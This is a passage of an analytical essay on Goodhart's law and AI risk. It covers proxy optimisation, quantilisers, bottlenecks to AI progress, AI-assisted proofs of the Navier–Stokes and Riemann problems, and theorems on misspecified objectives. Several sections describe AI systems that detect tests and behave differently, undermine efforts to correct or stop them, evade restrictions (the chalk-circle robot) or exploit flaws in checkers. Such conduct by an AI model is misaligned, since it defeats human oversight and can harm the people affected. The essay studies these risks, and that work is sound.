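Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide these failures into four types. Several of their examples involve wind, and a company that wants to generate as much wind power as possible can illustrate all four:

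- *Regressional*: The company measures the wind at 500 sites for a week and builds at the site with the highest reading. Part of that reading was luck, so the site is probably windier than most, but less windy than it looked.
- *Extremal*: Near the ground, wind speed rises with height, so the company plans towers of enormous height. The relationship changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which measurements from ordinary towers would not reveal.
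- *Causal*: The company packs hundreds of turbines into the windiest valley, and the turbines slow the wind. The original measurements were correct, but the company's own actions made them useless.
- *Adversarial*: The company pays landowners more for windier sites, and the landowners move the gauges to the roofs of their barns.

The best-known adversarial example is a story about colonial India, where the British supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the reward, which left more cobras than before.

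The simple model with a million candidates is a case of regressional failure, which reduces the gain from a stronger search but doesn't make its result worse, though the other types of failure can. Extremal failure is probably the most relevant to premise 3 because it depends on how far the search goes beyond what people have checked.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. The objection matters for AI because writers use the word for two different problems.

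Suppose a carmaker uses software that tries millions of engine settings and keeps the one with the lowest emissions on a test bench. It may find a setting that is clean only at the speeds used in the test. The software has no information about regulators, so this result isn't an attempt to fool them. Volkswagen, by contrast, used software that recognised the conditions of an official test and turned the emission controls fully on only then. US regulators announced this in 2015 and said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road.

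Both cars pass the test and pollute the air, but a regulator learns different things from giving each a surprise road test. If a blind search found the setting, the car will probably fail openly, and the result will be a fairly good guide to how it behaves on other roads. If the software's designers are thinking about the regulator, they may respond by programming the software to recognise road tests too. They will also prefer the flaws that regulators are least likely to notice, whereas a blind search selects whichever flaw scores best.

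Arbital's article describes the first problem by comparing the AI system to a genie that has no wish to thwart anybody and is only looking for very high values of the proxy. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI describes the second, under the heading of adversarial dynamics. An AI system that wanted power would have reasons to undermine people's efforts to understand, correct or stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to contain but isn't trying to spread.

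The first problem can turn into the second if developers keep whichever systems pass their checks, because they may end up keeping one that recognises the checks. This could happen without the developers' search modelling anyone, just as natural selection produced camouflage without any model of predators.

The mathematics of training doesn't change in response to a designer's precautions, so training isn't an opponent in the second sense, and researchers can study it with ordinary experiments. Their results become harder to trust once the system they are testing can tell it is in an experiment.

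### Whether the civilisation baseline is a threshold

Software companies release programs with flaws because they can usually find and patch the serious ones before attackers do too much damage. This approach would seem to fail for an AI system with more optimisation power than human civilisation. People can find and fix flaws in a weaker system's objective about as fast as the system exploits them, but the more powerful system can search for ways to exploit those flaws more effectively than all of humanity can search for fixes.

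Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, describes a small version of this problem. One part of an AI system suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the first part becomes much stronger than the second, it may find plans that exploit the second part's weaknesses. Garrabrant wants designs that don't depend on the two parts being equally strong. He also wants them to stay safe if the system becomes extremely capable and, as far as possible, to fail gracefully if it is weaker than expected. For instance, a system that acts on predictions of what people would approve of could go badly wrong if its predictions were poor.

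A simple model can show whether there is a real threshold at the point where the system and its human checkers are equally strong. Suppose an objective has 20 serious flaws, all equally easy to find, and that people and the AI system search for them independently. People patch the flaws they find first, and the system exploits any it finds before they do.

| AI's speed at finding flaws, compared with people's | Chance that people find a particular flaw first | Chance that people find all 20 first |
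|---|---|---|
| One-thousandth | 99.9% | 98% |
| One-hundredth | 99% | 82% |
| One-tenth | 91% | 15% |
| Equal | 50% | 0.0001% |
| Ten times | 9% | Practically zero |

The danger could begin while the system is still much slower than human civilisation at finding flaws. If a single exploit would be irreversible, people are already in serious trouble when the system is a tenth as fast as they are. If people can repair the damage each time, the danger depends on the share of flaws that the system finds first. This share rises gradually, with no jump when the two speeds are equal.

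The model leaves out flaws that the weaker side would never find. If the AI system could find every flaw that people could, plus some harder ones, there would be a real threshold, because once the system moved ahead, patching would become hopeless and hiring more checkers would not help much. Real flaws are probably a mixture of those that either side could find given enough time and those that only the stronger side could find. AI systems also have uneven abilities, so a system might overtake people at finding flaws in software long before it did so in contracts, which would produce many small thresholds instead of one large one.

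The model is too pessimistic in other ways. People can inspect an objective before they switch the system on, and they can switch the system off if they notice something wrong. One reader of Garrabrant's post doubted that the parts of a system would usually differ much in strength, especially if developers trained them the same way. People can also use AI to check AI. They already keep each other in check without understanding each other's brains, so a series of AI systems, each checking a slightly stronger one, might work too. It would fail if the checkers shared the flaw or cooperated with the system they were checking.

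A more capable checker is not automatically harder to fool. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) found that larger language models were not consistently more robust to attacks unless developers had trained them explicitly for safety. Larger models did, however, need fewer examples when they learned from attacks.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them. They point out that neither has an agreed measure and that no size of gap is a universal threshold. People may still have enough protection as the gap grows, or may already be unsafe while it stays constant. The civilisation baseline seems more like the point at which adding people can no longer solve the problem, even in principle, than the point at which flaws become dangerous.

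### Systems that may not pursue their score

The security argument mostly concerns systems that search for high proxy scores. Turner argues that trained systems don't necessarily do this. In his view, rewards during training strengthen whatever internal processes led to them, but don't necessarily make the system pursue reward. Similarly, a person may know that a drug would feel wonderful and still have no interest in taking it.

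Turner also objects to designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another grades them. Such a design gives the first part a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, so the grader would have to be almost perfect. He sees this as a fault in the design that other intelligent systems need not share. A father who wants his daughter to be happy doesn't search every possible plan for the one that would most convince him she is happy. A system that cared about the right things and understood the optimiser's curse could also consider fewer options, or distrust those that looked too good.

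Sienicki and Sienicki agree that training a system with rewards doesn't show that it maximises reward in use. So Turner's objection seems right against the claim that every trained system will attack its own objective. But three cases remain. Training is itself a search, as the boat-racing example showed. Developers sometimes generate many answers and keep the one with the highest rating, which is the same procedure as picking the best of a million. And users may tell a capable system to push some number as high as it can. Turner's cautious planner also has to care about what people want rather than about the score, and under premise 2 designers can't count on this.

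Other failures do not come from a search for flaws. Sienicki and Sienicki want investigators to establish whether a failure came from the objective, what the system learned, how it carried out its task, or some combination of these. Suppose a warehouse robot crushes a parcel. Its objective may have counted only the number of parcels moved. The objective may instead have penalised damage, but the robot never handled a fragile parcel in training. Or its gripper may have slipped. Defending the objective against a strong search would help in the first case but would not stop the gripper from slipping.

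### Whether a strong optimiser would rewrite its objective

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, objects that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover how to change its own objective and make its score infinite, after which it would do nothing.

His example is a puzzle with eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three grid. A program scores 100 minus the number of moves if it puts the tiles in order, and loses a point for each move if it doesn't. From his starting position, the best solution takes two moves and scores 98. If the program can replace its scoring rule with one that always gives infinity, no solution can score higher, and the tiles stay where they are.

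The weak point in Menezes's argument is that the program would judge the replacement by the rule it has when it decides, not by the new one. The new rule makes the change worth infinity, but under the current rule, one move that leaves the tiles out of order is worth −1, far less than 98. So a program whose goal is ordered tiles has no reason to make the change. The argument works better for a system whose goal is the score itself, whatever produces it.

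Even that system might be dangerous. People would probably switch off an expensive machine that did nothing, so a system trying to keep its infinite score would have a reason to stop them first. Menezes doesn't claim that strong AI would be safe. He accepts that the usual dangers apply to systems that are smarter than people but can't yet break the protections around their objectives. He also notes that better protection could, paradoxically, make a system more dangerous, because it would stay active for longer. In that time it might set off an evolutionary process, and he thinks evolved systems would put their own survival first.

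He also assumes that a superintelligence could, by definition, defeat any protection that people design. That doesn't follow, because a lock with no weakness would keep out even an intelligent burglar. It is reasonable to doubt that people can build such a lock, but the definition of superintelligence doesn't rule it out.

### Limiting the search

Designers could have a system treat its proxy objective as an estimate of what people want and avoid options where that estimate is uncertain. Arbital warns that this caution may disappear as the system learns more.

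In its example, designers define human values by some property of human brains. At first the system knows little about brains, so it treats somebody shouting "stop" as useful evidence. Later it scans a brain and becomes certain that, under the designers' definition, people should be given heroin. Further shouting then gives it no new information. The definition was wrong from the start, but the system didn't act on the error until it had learned enough about brains.

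Another approach is to limit how hard the system searches. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a *quantiliser*, which starts from a *base distribution* of actions that designers consider fairly safe, such as the actions a human worker might take. It ranks these actions by the proxy and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how likely each action was in the base distribution. If *q* is 1%, it picks from the top 1% of what the worker might have done.

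A quantiliser never picks any action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. So for any cost that can't be negative, including costs that nobody has thought of:

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the base distribution

If the human worker has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantiliser with *q* = 1% has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. This bound holds even if nobody knows where the flaws in the proxy are.

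In the model with a million candidates, a quantiliser that picks from the top 0.1% by proxy score gets a true value of about 2.4, compared with 3.4 for the candidate with the highest proxy score. But if one candidate in 100,000 is a disaster with a very high proxy score, the quantiliser has only a 1% chance of picking one, whereas the highest-scoring candidate will almost certainly be a disaster.

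The bound becomes weaker as the quantiliser optimises more. Choosing from the top 0.1% amounts to about 10 bits of optimisation, which is also the KL divergence between the quantiliser's choices and the base distribution. At 33 bits, the figure from the crude head count of humanity, 1/*q* is about 8 billion. Multiplying a one-in-a-million chance of disaster by 8 billion gives a bound of about 8,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Long plans also weaken the bound. If a quantiliser with *q* = 1% chooses each of ten steps separately, a particular harmful sequence could become up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely.

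A quantiliser also depends on the quality of its base distribution. Human workers make mistakes, and some cheat. If cheating raises the proxy score, the quantiliser may cheat up to 1/*q* times as often as the workers do. Quantilisers look useful for tasks where ordinary workers sometimes produce excellent results and rarely do serious harm. They are much less promising for getting an AI system to do safely what all of humanity could not.

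## Limits set by experiments, institutions and the people already using AI (from 2017)

Even if physics leaves AI plenty of room to improve, premise 1 could still fail for practical reasons.

### Intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible because so little of human intelligence is in the brain. Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet described the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and said that the environment currently limits what people achieve. He pointed out that about seven million people have IQs above 150 and that most never do anything that reaches the news. On this view, a much better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little.

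François Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower. Yudkowsky replied, in a piece MIRI published, that this describes human intelligence well from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 might look like magic to people from 1517.

But the comparison with 1517 partly supports Chollet. People had much the same brains then, so most of the difference came from five hundred years of books, instruments and trade. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) calls what grew in that time "techne". It defines intelligence as an individual's cognitive capacity, and techne as a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. A surgeon's techne includes her scanner and her anaesthetic.

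If techne is what matters, we need to know how quickly an AI system could acquire it. The system wouldn't have to start from 1517. If it has learned from most of what people have written, and can use their software and order from their factories, it begins with a large share of civilisation's techne. Chollet's argument is therefore much weaker against a system that a company has connected to these resources, though it remains strong against a clever but isolated program.

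In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) objects to the level of capability at which people usually start worrying about AI. She takes "superhuman" AI to mean systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Like Good's machine, such a system could still be far weaker than people working together.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work answers her points or that they no longer apply if the case for AI risk changes slightly. Here the change would be to replace the single system with many that cooperate, like Karnofsky's 300 million copies.

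### Small edges and long plans

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. Chess has fixed rules and no luck, so looking further ahead usually helps. In business and politics, unforeseen events accumulate, and beyond some point no planner can predict the outcome. Barak and Edelman noted that chief executives and politicians tend to score above average on cognitive tests, but not extraordinarily so, which would be odd if raw intelligence were the main thing a leader needed.

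A simple model shows how they could be right. Two firms start level, and the one with the better planner makes a single big decision that puts it one point ahead. Luck then moves the gap up or down each month, with a standard deviation of one point. After a month, the firm with the better planner is ahead 84% of the time. After 100 months, the accumulated luck has a standard deviation of ten points, and that firm is ahead only 54% of the time.

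The result is very different if the planner can decide again every month, because small advantages add up, as they do for a casino. If each decision is worth only a tenth of a point, the firm is ahead 54% of the time after one month, 84% after 100 months and 98% after 400.

So noise, like chaos, is mainly a problem for a system that never corrects its plan. Barak and Edelman would probably answer that people can correct their plans too. They claimed that an AI system with long-term goals would have little advantage over people who use AI for shorter tasks they can check.

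### Waiting for experiments

Suppose a ten-month project in a biology laboratory includes three months of waiting for cells to grow. AI can speed up the other seven months of reading, designing and analysing. If it does that work ten times as fast, the project takes 3.7 months. If it does the work instantly, the project still takes three months, so it finishes only 3.3 times as fast.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI can't speed up a share *f* of the work, and makes the rest *s* times as fast, then:

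overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*)

| Speed-up of the rest | 30% fixed | 10% fixed | 1% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.7 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 9.2 | 50 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 10 | 100 |

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is an extreme case. The company settled on its design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and US regulators authorised the vaccine that December. A perfect designer would have saved at most two days, but Moderna could work that quickly only because researchers had spent decades developing the underlying method, and better researchers might have developed it sooner.

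In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, encouraged people to think about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from more intelligence when other factors also limit progress. He listed the speed of the outside world, missing data and human rules among these factors. He expected them to hold AI back at first, and expected AI to find ways around many of them later. He guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

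That is a tenfold speed-up, so the fixed share of the work can be at most 10%. Alexander's "Bostromian superintelligence", which fits a century of technology into a year, would need that share to be at most 1%. If it is now nearer 30%, AI could not achieve either speed-up just by thinking faster about the same experiments, and would also have to reduce the time spent waiting.

A better planner can sometimes learn the same thing from fewer experiments. Say one of 1,000 vials is contaminated and each test takes a day. Someone who tests one vial a day will need about 500 days on average. A cleverer technician numbers the vials in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains a drop from every vial whose first digit is 1, the second contains a drop from every vial whose second digit is 1, and so on. She tests all ten at once. A day later, she writes 1 for each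 positive result and 0 for each negative one, which gives her the number of the contaminated vial.

No plan can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten of these tests, because each yes-or-no result gives at most one bit and the vial's number contains about ten. The technician can't shorten the day each test takes, but she has cut the total time from 500 days to one.

Some discoveries needed hardly any new data. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky goes much further and imagines a superintelligence that thinks of general relativity after seeing three frames of a falling apple. Even he claims only that the theory would be one hypothesis under consideration, so the system would still need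 more observations to test it.

Nobody knows how much of science resembles CRISPR rather than a vaccine trial. Amodei's estimate seems plausible for a field with many overlooked ideas, but it depends as much on a guess about that proportion as on a guess about AI.

### Waiting for people

An idea that works in the laboratory may still take decades to change much. This is the central argument of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and reorganising a firm or hospital around those products, which is slow. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change its surroundings,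 which depends on what people let it control.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes 2026 research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match.

If the 180% means that coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, then by Amdahl's law the other work would make up about 64% of the effort behind a release, and even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. This estimate is rough, since 180% is the top of the range and some of the extra code may never have been meant for release. The downloads are probably the more informative result, because people's time to try new apps doesn't grow with the number of apps AI can write.

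Competition may shorten these delays. A trading firm that waits for better evidence may lose its business to one that doesn't, although a hospital that waits will still have patients next year. A system acting against people's wishes would not need to wait for anyone to adopt it or reorganise around it.

An AI system might also persuade people to go along with it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

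That is evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because people often give money to causes they are glad to support. Persuading one donor is also much easier than persuading a ministry to hand over a power station. Several officials would have to agree, and each could ask a colleague, or another AI system, whether the request made sense.

### Proofs that need no laboratory

Mathematics avoids most of these delays. A proof doesn't depend on experiments on cells or adoption by customers, and mathematicians can write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If practical bottlenecks are what hold AI back in other fields, AI should progress unusually quickly in mathematics.

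In late 2025 the evidence was still weak. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found overlooked solutions online. Ten days later the company Harmonic announced that its system had solved another Erdős problem in six hours. The proof was new and passed a computer check, but it solved the easier of two versions of the problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős problems, compared its difficulty to that of a mathematics competition.

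On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a vortex tightens and spins faster and faster until the equations no longer give a finite speed.

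IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about what 440 people work in a year. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) adds that OpenAI had tried all six open Millennium problems, including P versus NP, and had not expected to solve any. The system left the other five unsolved.

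OpenAI published the Lean version along with the proof. In late November many people considered the result credible, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but the Clay Institute had not formally recognised it. By 4 December the institute still had not announced a prize.

The Riemann hypothesis fell next. It dates from 1859, and implies that the prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

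A proof this long, partly from an AI system, might prove a subtly different statement from the intended one, or exploit a bug in the checking software. So the volunteers wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then went through the proof. Two of these checkers came with a mathematical proof that they can never accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The checkers read an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

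The checkers don't need to be cleverer than Claude for this protection to work. But people can rarely check a business plan or a peace treaty this way, because nobody can write down exactly what makes one good.

The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that other checks confirmed a more general version, for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for wider classes of functions. Some repeat checks were still running on 22 November. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team later compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines and called it correct. That is less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

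Human understanding is taking much longer. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement of a formally verified proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but announced no decision about the prize. The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

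Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite the gap between one day and two years as an example of slow institutions. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck, which would leave understanding it as the slow part. But an AI system building on the theorem could start on 21 November, without waiting for the prize committee.

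Forecasters did badly at predicting when the hypothesis would be resolved. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some had expected it to stand until 2035. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested in October that people and AI might prove it by 2050. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude could not resolve it, though the attempt led to a smaller new result.

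Many experts had spent little time directly on the problem because they saw no clear way to solve it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Humanity as a whole never worked on it for even a day, so the result does not show that AI outperformed 167 years of full human effort. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had been working on a proof without AI for nearly 12 years and released an incomplete one on the same day as Alpöge. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that his former doctoral adviser found the draft credible. If someone can fill its gaps, one person will have come close to the same result alone.

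The proof is strong evidence that AI can help achieve goals that people had failed to reach for generations. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI can steer events in the world, since the hypothesis has no immediate practical use.

### People with AI as the baseline

Alpöge's proof also shows how hard it is to tell whether AI has outperformed humanity. Premise 1 compares the two, but humanity now includes people who use AI. If their tools improve as fast as the most capable AI systems, the human capability that AI must exceed will keep rising. Grace raised this possibility in her essay, where she doubted that AI agents would be radically better than people using AI tools that have no goals of their own.

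Alpöge says that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude made much of the technical progress. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he had not mastered some of the mathematics in the proof. Many mathematicians see the result as an early case of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could have made alone. If they are right, the proof raised the baseline of what human civilisation can do, and no AI system overtook that baseline.

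The mathematician Eugenia Cheng is less impressed by such help. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a triumph of engineering but have nothing to do with mountaineering. She may be right about what mathematics is for, but optimisation power is about which outcomes an optimiser can reach, so the proof counts however it was produced.

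The work on Navier–Stokes can look like a direct contest between AI and people who use it. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes how Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had a breakthrough on a related problem in August. OpenAI's agents, using a more capable, unreleased model, then needed less than four days.

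This was not a clean test, though. OpenAI started only after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and said he got no answer. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

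The episode does show that the tools people have can lag behind the best ones. If AI doubles in capability every six months and everyone outside the leading company gets each model six months late, their tools will keep improving but will always be half as capable as the company's own. Shorter delays and early access for outside experts would help.

Another weakness is that people may stop adding anything to what AI systems can do alone. In the early 2000s, chess players working with computers could beat the best programs playing alone. Today a grandmaster who overrules a top program will usually make its move worse. Once a field reaches that point, a person with an AI system achieves no more than the system does alone, so AI raises the baseline only while the system does what the person wants. If it doesn't, people must rely on their own abilities, which may have declined after years of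 disuse.

### The fields most and least open to AI

Mathematics is probably the field most open to a system stronger than humanity, because the system can check its results with little effort and doesn't need anyone to agree to them. Parts of programming where a computer can test the answer in seconds, such as speeding up an algorithm or finding a flaw in a program, are almost as open. One-to-one persuasion may be similarly open, given the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, although a system can practise it only as fast as people talk.

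Medicine is much less open. A trial of whether a pill prevents heart attacks over ten years takes ten years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result. AI could help look for such signs, so even this delay isn't completely fixed. Power stations also take years to build, but a builder can tell when one works.

Diplomacy and government look least open. Tests there are slow, opponents react, and people disagree about what counts as success. Even a cleverly drafted treaty has little effect until other governments sign it, and each of them can ask its own AI systems for advice first.

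An AI could use its abilities in a fast field to gain influence in a slow one. If it could find flaws in almost any software, it could get into a foreign ministry's computers without being good at diplomacy. It could also use money from a fast field to pay people in a slow one. The slow fields therefore protect people best when the systems that run them don't depend on software that AI can break into, and when no single person can hand over control.

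## Proofs about flawed objectives under strong optimisation (from 2020)

Premise 3 is that a search stronger than all human checking will find flaws that the checking missed. Most of the support so far comes from examples and simple models, which show that this can happen but not how often. Since 2020, several researchers have tried to prove that it happens for nearly every flawed objective, or to work out what such a proof would need. The assumptions behind these proofs are much easier to dispute than the mathematics.

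### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first released in 2020) studied proxy objectives that leave out part of what people value. In its model, the world has several attributes that compete for limited resources, and people want more of each. The proxy rises with some of these attributes and ignores the rest.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the scores for these four attributes, and the resource limit caps the sum of the squared scores at 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

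Suppose the site starts with scores of 1 for revenue and engagement and 7 for diversity and well-being, and the system gradually moves resources from the second pair to the first:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest true value | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Almost finished | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
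| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first. But the last step raises the proxy by only 1% and lowers the true value by almost 2 points.

A drop from 16 to 14.1 is small. A much worse result requires an omitted attribute that can fall a long way. Suppose two attributes have levels that can add up to at most zero, and each contributes −2^(−level) to the true value, so each one-unit drop in a level does twice as much harm as the one before. With both levels at 0, the true value is −2. If the proxy counts only one attribute, the true value ends up at about −32 when the other can fall to −5, and at about −1,024 when it can fall to −10.

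Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this. For any level of true value, however bad, fully optimising the proxy will lead to an outcome at least that bad if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. This is because in any state people would accept, the system could still raise the proxy by taking a little more from the omitted attribute. The highest proxy score therefore always lies outside the acceptable states.

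The theorem requires that changing the world far enough in any direction eventually leads to a world that is either impossible or bad. This holds if, for example, each extra unit of an attribute matters less than the one before. It fails if people are always happy to swap one attribute for another at the rate the world allows, because the system can then keep swapping forever without making anyone worse off.

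The theorem also assumes that the proxy ignores the omitted attributes completely, so it does not cover a proxy that gives well-being even a small weight. This is a strong assumption, because human ratings probably respond at least slightly to most things that people care about.

A proxy that includes everything that matters can still fail, because it can also reward the wrong things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers proxies that give a small reward for something useful only as a step towards the real goal. Suppose a charity scores itself 100 points for a vaccination campaign and 5 points for each year in which it has enough money to run one. A campaign uses up the money, and the charity then scores nothing for the 50 years it takes to save up again. Running a campaign whenever it can would earn about 2 points a year, while keeping the money earns 5. The charity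 therefore gets its highest score by keeping the money and never vaccinating anyone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two fixes. The system could leave the omitted attributes as they are, although this is difficult if nobody has a list of them. Or people could update the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever matters most to them at the time. In the website example, people would stop the system when all four scores reached 5.

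Regular updates guarantee an improvement only if the system wastes no resources, doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the updates. If it can waste resources, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. A system with more optimisation power than humanity might well break the conditions about speed and interference.

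### What a model of extinction would need

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) considers a much stronger claim, called "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". In its weak version, almost any goal would lead to human extinction if pursued to the extreme. A "quantitative version" would include an estimate of how much optimisation this takes for each goal. The paper takes no position on whether even the weak version is true. Someone could accept the weak version and still think that no AI system will ever optimise hard enough for it to matter.

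They set out a typical argument for the weak version in four steps:

1. People's attempts to specify their values will be imperfect, because concepts like "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. A system with a misspecified goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their surroundings. People might also object to the disruption, which would give the system a reason to get rid of them first.
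4. Restrictions will not hold a powerful enough system.

To illustrate the last step, they imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone outside to act for it, build a second robot without that order, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody foresaw.

Kovarik and colleagues ask what a mathematical model would have to include before it could test the argument, but they don't try to prove any of it. They compare this to a dispute about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle that dispute, however accurate it is otherwise.

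For the argument about extinction, they conclude that a model needs at least these features:

- The things people care about must be built out of smaller parts. A game with one button for "help" and another for "harm" is too simple.
- The system must be able to change or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- There must be some way around restrictions, such as other agents to manipulate, the ability to make copies, restrictions that are physical objects, or effects unknown to the designers.

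The model should also be a serious attempt to represent reality, and be simple enough for experts to prove which strategies are nearly the best. These requirements conflict, because the real world has all the listed features but is far too complicated for such proofs, and decision problems simple enough for proofs leave out most of the features. Experiments might require building the systems that people are worried about. The paper therefore suggests that the risk of extinction from AI, if there is one, may be "invisible" to current scientific methods.

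By this standard, the website model can't test the argument for extinction, because its attributes aren't derived from anything more basic and it has no restrictions for the system to get around. It can still test one part of the argument, that a system will sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out.

Kovarik and colleagues allow for splitting the question up like this, which seems the more promising approach and also weakens the suggestion that the risk is invisible. At most, their conditions show that no single manageable model can settle the whole argument. In the rocket dispute, for example, people could make a lot of progress just by measuring how fast the Moon moves.

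### Rare but enormous errors

Developers often train language models on human feedback. People choose between pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Because these scores contain errors, developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original language model, which is meant to keep the new model's answers similar to the original's. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when this penalty is enough.

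As in the simple model of Goodhart's curse, the score is the true value plus an error. The answer depends mostly on how often the error is extremely large. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding a level *t* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*.

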